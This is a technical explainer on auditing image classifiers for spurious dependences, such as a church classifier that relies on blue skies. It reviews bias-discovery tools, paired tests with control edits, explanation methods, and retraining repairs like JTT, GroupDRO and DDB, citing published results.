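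Web images may also differ in style from the ones the classifier was built for (domain shift). To test the effect of this, the researchers retrieved images from CelebA and ImageNet instead of the web. The share of known biases found in the right direction hardly changed on CelebA (11.7%, versus 12.3% for Bing), and for the ResNet-50 it was 8.3%, between the results for Bing and CC12M. They conclude that domain shift is not the only source of error and that retrieval noise remains a major one.

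Guimard and colleagues then restricted retrieval to images with the correct class label. For the ResNet-50, the share of known biases found in the right direction fell from 8.3% to 5.2%, and the share found in the wrong direction fell from 9.6% to 4.5%. Agreement with biases measured from LLaVA-1.5's labels, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.28 to 0.40. They interpret these changes as a gain in precision, but both shares may have fallen because the retrieved sets overlapped. If they again took 20 images per caption from the 50 in each class, the sets for "clear" and "overcast" would have shared many pictures, which would have shrunk the differences between them.

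### An agent that revises its hypotheses

Classifier-to-Bias draws up its list once and never changes it, but SAIA, the agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, uses the results of each experiment to choose the next. It looks at the real images the classifier scores highest, proposes explanations, and generates or edits pictures to test them. When it reaches a conclusion, a second language model writes prompts for ten pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. If the two groups' average scores are too close, the agent studies the exceptions and starts again. It can do this up to ten times but usually stops after two to four rounds.

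In one run, the agent first concluded that a classifier recognised teddy bears better in educational settings. It revised this hypothesis after the test pictures with the highest scores turned out to be those of a child holding or playing with a bear. An audit of the church classifier might similarly move from "churches in the countryside" to "churches under blue skies".

To test the agent, the researchers built 130 classifiers with 18 kinds of known dependence. Each classifier combines an object detector with a second model that checks for a condition, such as a beach background, and lowers the score if the condition is absent. GPT-4 then compared the agent's description of each dependence with one from a rival method and chose the one closer to the truth. For strong dependences, it preferred the agent's description 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the rival, a modest advantage over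 the 50% that would mean no preference. The researchers also used the descriptions to predict which new pictures would score high or low. These predictions improved over successive rounds and approached those made from the true description.

The agent found both conditions in four of five classifiers that required two together, but in only one of five that accepted either one. The researchers suggest that it stops looking once it has found one. For example, if a church classifier gave high scores to churches with either a clear sky or a green lawn, the agent might report the lawn and never test the sky.

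The researchers also looked for dependences in two widely used models and checked them on real photographs. CLIP's match score for "wine glass" differed by 0.06 between generated pictures with and without the suspected cue, but by 0.01 between real ones. The agent also reported that YOLOv8, a detector used in driving research, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Its scores with and without crosswalks differed more in real photographs (0.49 and 0.07) than in generated ones (0.54 and 0.33). However, real streets with and without crosswalks also differ in other ways, such as how far away the pedestrians are, so the larger difference is not necessarily better evidence that the model relies on crosswalks.

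### Reading words from the weights

An auditor who has the training images can look for associations without testing any pictures. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called BEE, which trains a single linear layer on top of CLIP, a model that represents images and phrases in the same space. The layer has one vector of weights for each class, which starts as CLIP's representation of the class name and moves during training. If most training photographs of churches have blue skies, the vector for "church" should drift towards "blue sky".

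The candidate phrases come from automatic captions of the training images. A language model and a dictionary remove phrases that name a class, and BEE scores the rest:

$$s_k(c)=w_k^{\top}v(c)-\min_{k'}\,w_{k'}^{\top}v(c)$$

where $w_k$ is the trained vector for class $k$ and $v(c)$ is CLIP's vector for phrase $c$. If "blue sky" has a similarity of 0.25 to the "church" vector and 0.17 to the "other" vector, its score for "church" is 0.08. Subtracting the lowest similarity removes phrases that are equally close to every class.

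BEE doesn't need labelled counter-examples. Even if no church photograph showed an overcast sky, "grey sky" could still appear in the captions of warehouse photographs and get a high score for "other". The method would miss this condition if every class lacked overcast skies, because no caption would mention them.

On ImageNet, BEE linked "firemen" to the class "fire truck". Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen, and checked that none of the second set contained a fire truck. A CLIP model trained on ImageNet recognised the peafowl in all of the first set but only 5.3% of the second, and classified 93.4% of the second set as "fire truck". The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained separately on ImageNet fell from 100% to 30.1%, which suggests that the association comes from ImageNet rather than from CLIP. Accuracy was 50% on 20 pictures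 from another generator. The researchers say a small set of news photographs gave similar results. The experiment shows a strong dependence, but peafowl rarely appear with firemen, so it gives little indication of how many ordinary photographs the classifier gets wrong.

The test on Waterbirds is closer to the church case, because the researchers removed every waterbird on land and every landbird on water from the training set. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 43.2%. Adding a penalty that kept the class vectors equally distant from BEE's phrases raised it to 57.9%. The same penalty with randomly chosen phrases gave 46.6%, so most of the gain came from BEE's choice of phrases. On CelebA, the penalty with BEE's phrases raised worst-group accuracy only from 9.6% to 10.4%.

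BEE gives only indirect evidence about a client's church classifier unless that classifier is also built on CLIP. Otherwise, the auditor would have to train a new linear layer on the client's photographs, and the results would show what a CLIP model can learn from those photographs, which may differ from what the client's network learned.

### Associations in a ranking

*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks for unexpected associations in unlabelled images. It studies image search, where a model such as CLIP ranks pictures by how well they match a query. The software captions every picture, extracts objects and descriptions from the captions, and merges those with the same meaning. For each of these features, it takes the share of top-ranked pictures that have it and subtracts the share of all pictures that have it. It repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data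 and reports the features for which the difference is clearly not zero.

An auditor could adapt this to a church classifier by ranking photographs by their "church" score. All the photographs should show churches, because otherwise the ranking might just reflect which ones do. If 50% of all the photographs are overcast but only 10% of the top-ranked ones are, the difference for "overcast" is −0.40.

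Captions often leave out the sky, but Parent and colleagues prove that this need not reverse the result. If the captioning model mentions a feature in a share $\alpha$ of the pictures that have it and a share $\beta$ of those that don't, the expected difference is

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}}=(\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

The sign is correct as long as $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$. If captions mention one in five overcast skies and never mention one that isn't there, −0.40 becomes −0.08. The proof assumes that the captioning model makes errors at the same rate on the top-ranked pictures as on the rest, which may not hold if the top-ranked pictures are unusually clear or well composed.

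Small samples can still produce the wrong sign. The paper's guarantee covers differences larger than

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\tfrac1k+\tfrac1n\right)\ln\tfrac4\delta}$$

where $k$ is the number of top-ranked pictures, $n$ is the size of the collection and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of error. With the top 100 of 2,000 pictures and a risk of 5%, the limit is 0.15. An observed difference of −0.08 would fall short of it, while captions that mentioned four overcast skies in five would give −0.32 and pass.

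In a test with a known answer, the researchers turned half of a set of television pictures black and white and searched for "expensive". None of the top 20 results was black and white, and the software correctly listed black and white as the most biased feature. Of 15 associations found in one collection of faces, 14 had the same sign in another. The evidence from Waterbirds is weaker. The software extracted words such as "water" and "forest" from the captions, which shows that it can describe the backgrounds but not that it linked them to a type of bird.

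Parent and colleagues also used the sixteen most biased phrases for each query to predict which pictures would rank in the top 5%. The average AUROC was 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The phrases evidently capture much of what determines a ranking, but some of this may be legitimate, since a search for jewelry should favour some descriptions over others.

### What a list of words can miss

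The list of proposals was the main weakness of Classifier-to-Bias. The language model failed to propose 71% of the known biases on CelebA and about 67% on ImageNet-X. On CelebA, only another 10% were missed because of retrieval through Bing. Some of the missing proposals may be due to wording, because software had to match the proposals with the official names of the attributes. A looser matching standard reduced total misses on CelebA from 81% to 60%, but the researchers found that it also accepted too many false matches.

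Weather is probably an easy condition for a language model to propose. When the researchers asked three small language models what might affect a smile classifier, all three listed lighting, though only one listed the background. SAIA's instructions also list lighting as a possible bias and include sample code that edits a picture to make it snow. But a model could propose "cloudy" as a single value, which would group pictures of white clouds in a blue sky with fully overcast ones. SAIA's descriptions were also less accurate when a classifier's dependence contradicted a stereotype, as with an apron detector that responded more strongly to men. According to the SAIA paper, confirmation bias in the language model is a likely reason.

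Guimard and colleagues reply that searching through a classifier's mistakes has the opposite limitation, since it can reveal only conditions present in the available images. They regard the two approaches as complementary. If the client's own photographs are available, an auditor could also add phrases from their captions to the language model's list.

Some cues are hard to put into words. In the earlier experiment with tinted cats and dogs, the classifier failed because of a relation between colour channels that nobody would see by eye. No caption would mention such a cue, so BEE and SPELUNKA would miss it, and a language model would be unlikely to propose it. SAIA's benchmark can't show how often this happens, because the researchers planted only dependences that a short phrase can describe, such as a preference for wooden benches. Guimard and colleagues point out that a language model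 can at least suggest invisible causes, such as the hospital or scanner that produced a medical image. To test these, the auditor would need records of where each image came from.

The last difficulty is that the kinds of images missing from the training set may also be missing from the web. None of these papers measures how often this happens, but overcast churches need not be common on the web, because the method needs only 20 images of them. A fixed collection is more likely to have too few. Suppose 6,000 of the images in CC12M show churches and 1% of those are overcast. The search would then have to find a third of the 60 suitable images. Guimard and colleagues found that CLIP's retrieval became less accurate as the number of images requested approached the number that existed. For combinations of facial attributes in CelebA, only a little over 40% of the results were correct even when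 they requested 1% of the matching images.

Switching from CC12M to Bing gives access to far more pictures, but Bing returns something for almost any caption. If it has no photographs of timber churches in fog, it may return timber churches in sunshine or stone churches in fog. The classifier could do well on these, and the report would then show a score near zero for fog. An auditor should therefore record how many of the retrieved pictures match each caption, and mark a condition as untested if too few do.

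## Confirming the cause with controlled tests and retraining

The audits described so far identify only a suspected cause, for example that a classifier misses churches because their skies are overcast. The auditor still has to show that the classifier's predictions depend on the sky, and then that they do so because the training photographs included too few churches under overcast skies. Tests with edited pictures can show the dependence, but showing its cause usually requires retraining the classifier.

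### A paired test with a control edit

In a hypothetical example, a classifier recognises 180 of 200 churches photographed under clear skies. The auditor edits every photograph to make the sky overcast and runs the classifier again. It now misses 30 churches it had recognised before and recognises 6 it had missed, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 78%.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, checks whether chance could explain the drop. It ignores the 164 photographs on which the classifier was right both times or wrong both times. If the edit made no difference on average, the other 36 should split about evenly between the two directions. The test statistic is

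$$\frac{(30-6)^2}{30+6}=16$$

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value as high as 16 less than once in 10,000 tests. The 95% interval for the drop runs from about 6 to 18 points.

This shows that the edit lowers accuracy, but the generator may have changed more than the weather, for example by blurring the steeple. So the auditor also runs a control edit, using the same generator to replace each sky with a different clear sky. Suppose this lowers accuracy by 2 points, leaving 176 churches correctly classified. About 10 of the 12 points are then due to the overcast sky. To test those 10 points, the auditor compares the two edited versions of each photograph. If the classifier is right only on the clear version of 28 churches and only on the overcast version of 8, the statistic is 11.1 and the interval runs from about 4 to 16 points.

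Control edits can noticeably reduce accuracy. *ImageNet-E* (2023) started with 4,352 photographs of animals and used a diffusion model to change their backgrounds. As a control, the researchers added noise to the photographs and then removed it without asking for any change. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy three of the classifiers lost.

| Classifier | No intended change | More complex background |
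|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.97 | 13.35 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.69 | 4.86 |
| CLIP, without further training | 4.88 | 15.28 |

The researchers call the control losses negligible next to the effects of the edits. That is fair for ConvNeXt-B, but for CLIP the control accounts for nearly a third of the loss. An auditor should therefore run the control on the client's own classifier instead of relying on a figure from another one.

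The control should also change as much of the picture as the real edit does. ResNet-50 still lost 7.30 points when the researchers made the backgrounds simpler instead of more complex. Measured against that loss, the added complexity accounts for about 6 points, compared with about 11 when measured against the control with no intended change. In the church test, redrawing the sky as another clear sky is a better control than leaving it alone.

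Models that answer questions about pictures are sensitive to editing too. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) had an editor remove one object from each of 500 pictures, which changed 9.4% of one model's answers. As a control, the researchers told the editor to preserve the picture, and 3.6% of the answers still changed. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, the figures were 13.8% and 8.0%. Without the control, a reader would have attributed every change that followed a removal to the missing object.

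The same researchers discarded most of their edits. Only 2,841 of 8,000 candidates from one collection passed the automatic checks, so an auditor who wants 200 good pairs may need to generate several hundred. One check rejected any edit that changed more than 20% of the pixels. That limit makes sense for removing a backpack, but it would reject many good edits that make the sky overcast, because the sky often fills a third of a photograph.

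The wording of the instructions can also affect the result. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) shows an example in which an edit with the word "old" added glasses to a man's face, but the same edit did not add them when the original picture was described differently. An auditor should change only the words for the weather between the two skies, and try more than one phrasing.

Finally, the auditor can repeat the test on warehouses, as with the web images. If the classifier gets worse at those too, the edit may simply have made buildings harder to see.

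### Checking the result on real photographs

The next test should use real overcast photographs, because a classifier can change its answer when the sky is edited and still classify real overcast scenes correctly. For example, the view along a railway line reliably changed a classifier's answer in generated pictures but caused few errors in real photographs of trains.

The number of photographs needed depends on the size of the drop. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from accuracy $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual 5% level, the auditor needs about

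$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

photographs of each kind. For a fall from 90% to 80%, $n$ is 196, so the auditor needs about 200 clear and 200 overcast photographs. The classifier in the running example falls from 98% to 50%, and about 15 of each would be enough to detect that.

Photographing the same churches in both kinds of weather is more efficient. If the classifier got one photograph right and the other wrong in 18% of the pairs, as in the invented example, about 140 pairs would be enough. Pairing also rules out the possibility that the overcast photographs show smaller or more unusual churches. A fixed outdoor camera could easily supply such pairs, but 140 pairs of the same church would provide little evidence about churches in general.

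Edited and real photographs will sometimes give different results. If real clouds cause a 20-point drop and editing only the sky causes a 10-point drop, the rest may come from the duller light on the building, which the edit did not reproduce. If the edit causes a drop but real clouds cause almost none, the auditor should doubt the edit or conclude that the dependence is real but seldom matters.

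### What explanation methods can reveal

Software meant to show why a classifier gave its answer is appealing because it could save the work of editing church photos and taking new ones. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested three kinds in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Feature attribution marks the pixels that most affected an answer. Concept activation measures how strongly a class responds to a concept that the user has named. Training point ranking lists the training images that most influenced an answer.

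Adebayo and colleagues trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background planted as a cue in the images of one class. To confirm that a classifier depended on the cue, they used an intervention similar to the paired test. They added the cue to images that lacked it and that the classifier had assigned to other classes, then measured the share that switched to the cue's class. They called a classifier "spurious" if the share was above 85% and "normal" if it was below 10% for every cue. They therefore tested the methods on far stronger dependences than the one in the invented church example, where 30 of the 180 recognised churches, or 17%, switched to "other".

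Even so, attribution maps often gave false alarms. The researchers used structural similarity, where 1 means identical, to compare each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag. On tagged photographs of dogs, the maps for classifiers that relied on the tag scored 0.71 to 0.88, depending on the method, and the maps for classifiers that ignored it scored 0.73 to 0.81. A map that highlighted the tag was therefore not enough to tell whether the classifier relied on it. Concept activation was less prone to false alarms, but it detected the tag and the stripes only when the researchers tested for them by name. Neither the attribution methods nor concept activation detected background blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

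They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For the classifiers that relied on a planted cue, people who saw no explanation gave a median score of 4. Those who saw explanations but had no warning about possible cues were a little more cautious, with a median of 3 for each of the three methods, but did not reject the classifiers. Among people who had been told what to look for, only those using concept activation rejected them, with a median of 2.

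*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may detect cues the user does not suspect. It also notes that researchers have no agreed way to compare these methods, which may explain part of the disagreement. An auditor who already suspects that the classifier relies on the sky gains little from a map that highlights it, because the paired test measures that dependence directly.

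### Using a second classifier to read the edit

Counterfactual alignment, the method that Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, propose, works in the opposite direction. The software edits a picture to lower the classifier's score, usually by 0.6, without any instruction about what to change. It then runs a second classifier on the original and edited pictures to find out whether a particular property changed. If $f_b$ is the classifier under audit, $f_1$ the second one, and $x'$ the edited version of picture $x$, the relative change is

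$$R=\frac{f_1(x')-f_1(x)}{f_b(x')-f_b(x)}$$

In the church case, the second classifier would recognise overcast skies. If an edit lowers "church" from 0.9 to 0.3 and raises "overcast" from 0.2 to 0.5, $R$ is −0.5. A value near zero means the edit barely changed the sky.

The researchers tested the method on a known dependence by adding 0.3 times the score of an arched-eyebrows classifier to the score of a smile classifier. On one example picture, $R$ for arched eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97. They also found that a correlation in the data is a poor guide to what a classifier uses. In CelebA, the labels "male" and "big nose" are strongly correlated, but edits that changed one classifier's answer hardly changed the other's. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" are only weakly correlated, yet their classifiers' answers changed together.

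The second classifier can mislead the auditor. Suppose a team trains a weather classifier on the client's photographs, where few overcast pictures show a church. The classifier may learn to label pictures "overcast" partly because they show no church. An edit that removes the steeple would then raise the "overcast" score even if the sky stayed blue. Cohen and colleagues suggest using several such classifiers trained on different datasets. For weather, the auditor could train one on pictures of fields and streets.

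### Filling the gap and retraining

Even a perfect paired test cannot show why a classifier relies on blue skies to recognise churches. The client may have started from a network that already associated the two, or overcast churches may be harder to recognise whatever the training photographs show. To test whether the lack of overcast churches in the training set is responsible, the auditor retrains the classifier with photographs of them added, and compares it with one retrained with the same number of extra photographs, none showing overcast churches.

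The table shows how adding 900 photographs of churches to the earlier collection of 1,000 churches and 1,000 other buildings would change the evidence that an ideal classifier takes from an overcast sky.

| Churches added | Clear / overcast churches | Overcast sky adds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 950 / 50 | −2.30 |
| 900 overcast | 950 / 950 | 0 |
| 900 clear | 1,850 / 50 | −2.94 |
| 900 in the original proportions | 1,805 / 95 | −2.30 |

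If adding overcast churches removes the dependence and adding clear ones does not, the gap is very probably the cause. Adding only clear churches makes the gap slightly worse, which would exaggerate the difference between the two retrained classifiers. Adding 855 clear and 45 overcast churches instead avoids this. Each of these additions also makes churches nearly twice as common as other buildings, which pushes every answer towards "church". An auditor can avoid that by replacing 450 of the clear churches with overcast ones in one training set and with other clear ones in another, then comparing the retrained classifiers.

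All the additional photographs should come from the same source, because otherwise better cameras or more typical churches could explain the improvement. The auditor should also train each version several times with different random starting values. *From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) reports a worst-group accuracy of 30.6% for ordinary training on one collection, with a spread of 5.4 points, so comparing only one run of each version could easily mislead the auditor.

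Retraining should narrow the accuracy gap between clear and overcast skies, not just raise accuracy overall, since extra photographs may improve the classifier in all weathers. *ImageNet-E*, for example, gave objects random new backgrounds during training, using 8,781 training images. Accuracy rose from 83.7% to 85.0% on its edited photographs and slightly more, from 77.5% to 79.0%, on ordinary ImageNet photographs. These averages give no sign that the training made the classifier less dependent on backgrounds in particular.

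The closest published experiment to the church test comes from Qraitem and colleagues. They trained networks to recognise smiling in portraits where most people of one sex smiled and most of the other did not. Some of the networks first trained on generated portraits. One generated set copied the imbalance of the real portraits, and another contained equal numbers in every group. The results below are averaged over several strengths of imbalance.

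| Generated portraits | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.9% |
| With the same imbalance | 69.6% |
| Balanced | 82.3% |

Adding unbalanced generated portraits gained 10.7 points, and balancing them gained another 12.7, which is good evidence that the imbalance was part of the cause. A team that compared only the first and last rows would have credited balancing with both gains, almost twice the improvement it produced.

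If overcast skies are missing from every class, the auditor has to add overcast pictures of other buildings as well as churches. If only churches were added, every overcast image in the training set would show a church, and the classifier could learn to treat cloud as evidence for "church".

### Repairs that need fewer new photographs

If collecting 900 overcast church images is too expensive, a team can give more weight in training to any the collection already contains. With 950 clear-sky and 50 overcast church images, counting each overcast one 19 times gives the two groups equal influence. GroupDRO, a group-robust training method, adjusts the weights during training and gives more to whichever group the network is doing worst on. Both methods need condition labels, and neither can help if the collection has no overcast church images.

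Just Train Twice, or JTT, doesn't need condition labels on the training images. It trains one network briefly, finds the images that network misclassifies, and trains a second network with extra weight on them. Some of those images will show churches under overcast skies, but others may be mislabelled or just difficult.

Last-layer retraining, also known as deep feature reweighting, refits only the network's final layer, which turns its internal features into an answer, on a small set of images with equal numbers in each group. If this restores accuracy on overcast churches, the network could already detect a steeple against cloud but gave the sky too much weight. If it fails, the network may never have learned to recognise steeples in poor light, and the team will probably need more photographs.

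*DDB* (Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) instead generates the missing combinations. Its method, diffusion driven balancing, keeps a photograph's background and replaces the object. For churches, it would take a photograph of a warehouse under a grey sky and paint a church over the warehouse, so that the cloud is real, whereas most methods would paint clouds into a photograph of a church under a clear sky. The table shows the paper's comparison, with worst-group accuracy first and average accuracy second. The figures for JTT and last-layer retraining come from earlier papers.

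| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% / 90.2% | 42.2% / 96.0% | 67.0% / 73.9% |
| JTT | 86.7% / 93.3% | 81.1% / 88.0% | 64.6% / 74.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% / 93.3% | 88.3% / 91.3% | 72.8% / 77.5% |
| DDB | 93.0% / 93.6% | 85.8% / 87.3% | 81.2% / 81.3% |

On Waterbirds, refitting one layer worked as well as generating new pictures, so the ordinary network had evidently learned enough about birds. Generated pictures helped more on MetaShift, where pets are correlated with the objects around them. All three repairs lowered average accuracy on CelebA by 4.7 to 8.7 points, so a team should check that its users will encounter the rare groups.

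The generated pictures needed heavy filtering. On MetaShift, the software discarded 299 of the 400 pictures in which it had tried to turn a dog into a cat. Without filtering, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.0% to 91.3% on Waterbirds and from 85.8% to 81.7% on CelebA. One check discards a picture if the original classifier is still confident in the old class, on the assumption that the edit failed. But a classifier that depends heavily on the sky may confidently label a good picture of a church under an overcast sky as "other", and the check would then discard one of the pictures most useful for retraining.

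These results show that the repairs work, but not what caused the fault. Last-layer retraining could correct a dependence that the network already had before it was trained on the client's photographs. In the Waterbirds experiments, the researchers knew the cause because they had built the imbalance into the data. A client's auditor doesn't know the cause in advance, so they still need the comparison with additional photographs that don't fill the gap.

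### When generated pictures bring a new bias

Generated pictures can hide the original problem without fixing it. Suppose the 900 additional overcast churches all come from an image generator, and the network can detect the faint traces that generators leave. Every generated picture shows a church, so the network can label those pictures correctly from the traces. The real photographs still include 50 overcast churches and 500 other overcast buildings, so a grey sky in a real photograph remains as strong evidence against "church" as before.

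Qraitem and colleagues prove that adding generated images can never fully remove this problem. Their theorem concerns the data, so it does not prove that a network will exploit the difference, but their experiments suggest that networks do. They used SpuCo Animals, a collection of dog and bird images in which the background predicts the class. The table shows worst-group accuracy on real and generated test images.

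| How the team used generated pictures | Real | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Added them to fill the rare groups | 59.5% | 68.7% |
| Added a balanced generated set | 48.9% | 80.7% |
| Trained on a balanced generated set first, then on real pictures | 72.6% | 89.2% |

Every approach improved on ordinary training without generated pictures, which scored 30.6% on the real ones. The researchers' own method scored highest. It keeps the two kinds of picture in separate stages of training, so learning to tell them apart helps the network less.

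The middle row gives auditors a reason to be cautious about the paired test. A network retrained on generated pictures might pass a test with edited skies and still miss real churches in November. UMO's retraining may have this problem, because it used the same kind of edited images for training and testing. After any repair with generated pictures, the auditor should therefore repeat the check on real photographs not used in training.

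### When one repair strengthens another dependence

A church classifier may depend on several things at once. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that reducing a model's dependence on one shortcut increases its dependence on others. UrbanCars, the collection of composite car pictures, can be used to test for this. According to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), the background and the second object each match the type of car in 95% of the training images, independently of each other. Only about 20 of the 8,000 images should have neither cue matching the car, so a network that stops using one cue can still do very well with the other.

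Gradient starvation offers one explanation. Once a repair makes the sky uninformative, the network makes errors again, and training pushes it to use other features to reduce them. It may learn steeples, but it may also learn lawns if they are common around the churches in the collection. Cues also differ in strength. *MiMu* (2025) planted backgrounds and watermarks in a version of ImageNet and found that the network relied more on the backgrounds than on the watermarks. An auditor who tests only the strongest cue could miss a weaker one that becomes important after the repair.

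The new photographs can also create a new dependence. Suppose half of the original churches and half of the other buildings have a lawn in front, so a lawn carries no information about whether a building is a church. If all 900 additional overcast churches come from an archive of village churches with lawns, about 74% of the churches in the enlarged collection have one. A lawn now adds 0.39 to the log-odds of "church", and its absence subtracts 0.64. The classifier would do better on November photographs but worse on churches in paved city squares.

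A repair can strengthen the dependence it was meant to remove. Cohen and colleagues measured how much edits that changed a waterbird classifier's answer also changed a water classifier's answer. The relative change was 0.35 for the ordinary network, 0.25 for one trained with GroupDRO, and 0.42 for one trained with JTT. On birds shown against backgrounds unusual for their type, GroupDRO raised the AUC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) from 0.69 to 0.92, while JTT lowered it to 0.65. Yazdan Parast and colleagues, however, found that JTT improved worst-group accuracy on the same collection by 12 points. The two papers used different trained networks, and small choices in training may explain the contrast. An auditor should therefore repeat the paired test on the repaired church classifier, for the sky and for every other condition raised in the audit.
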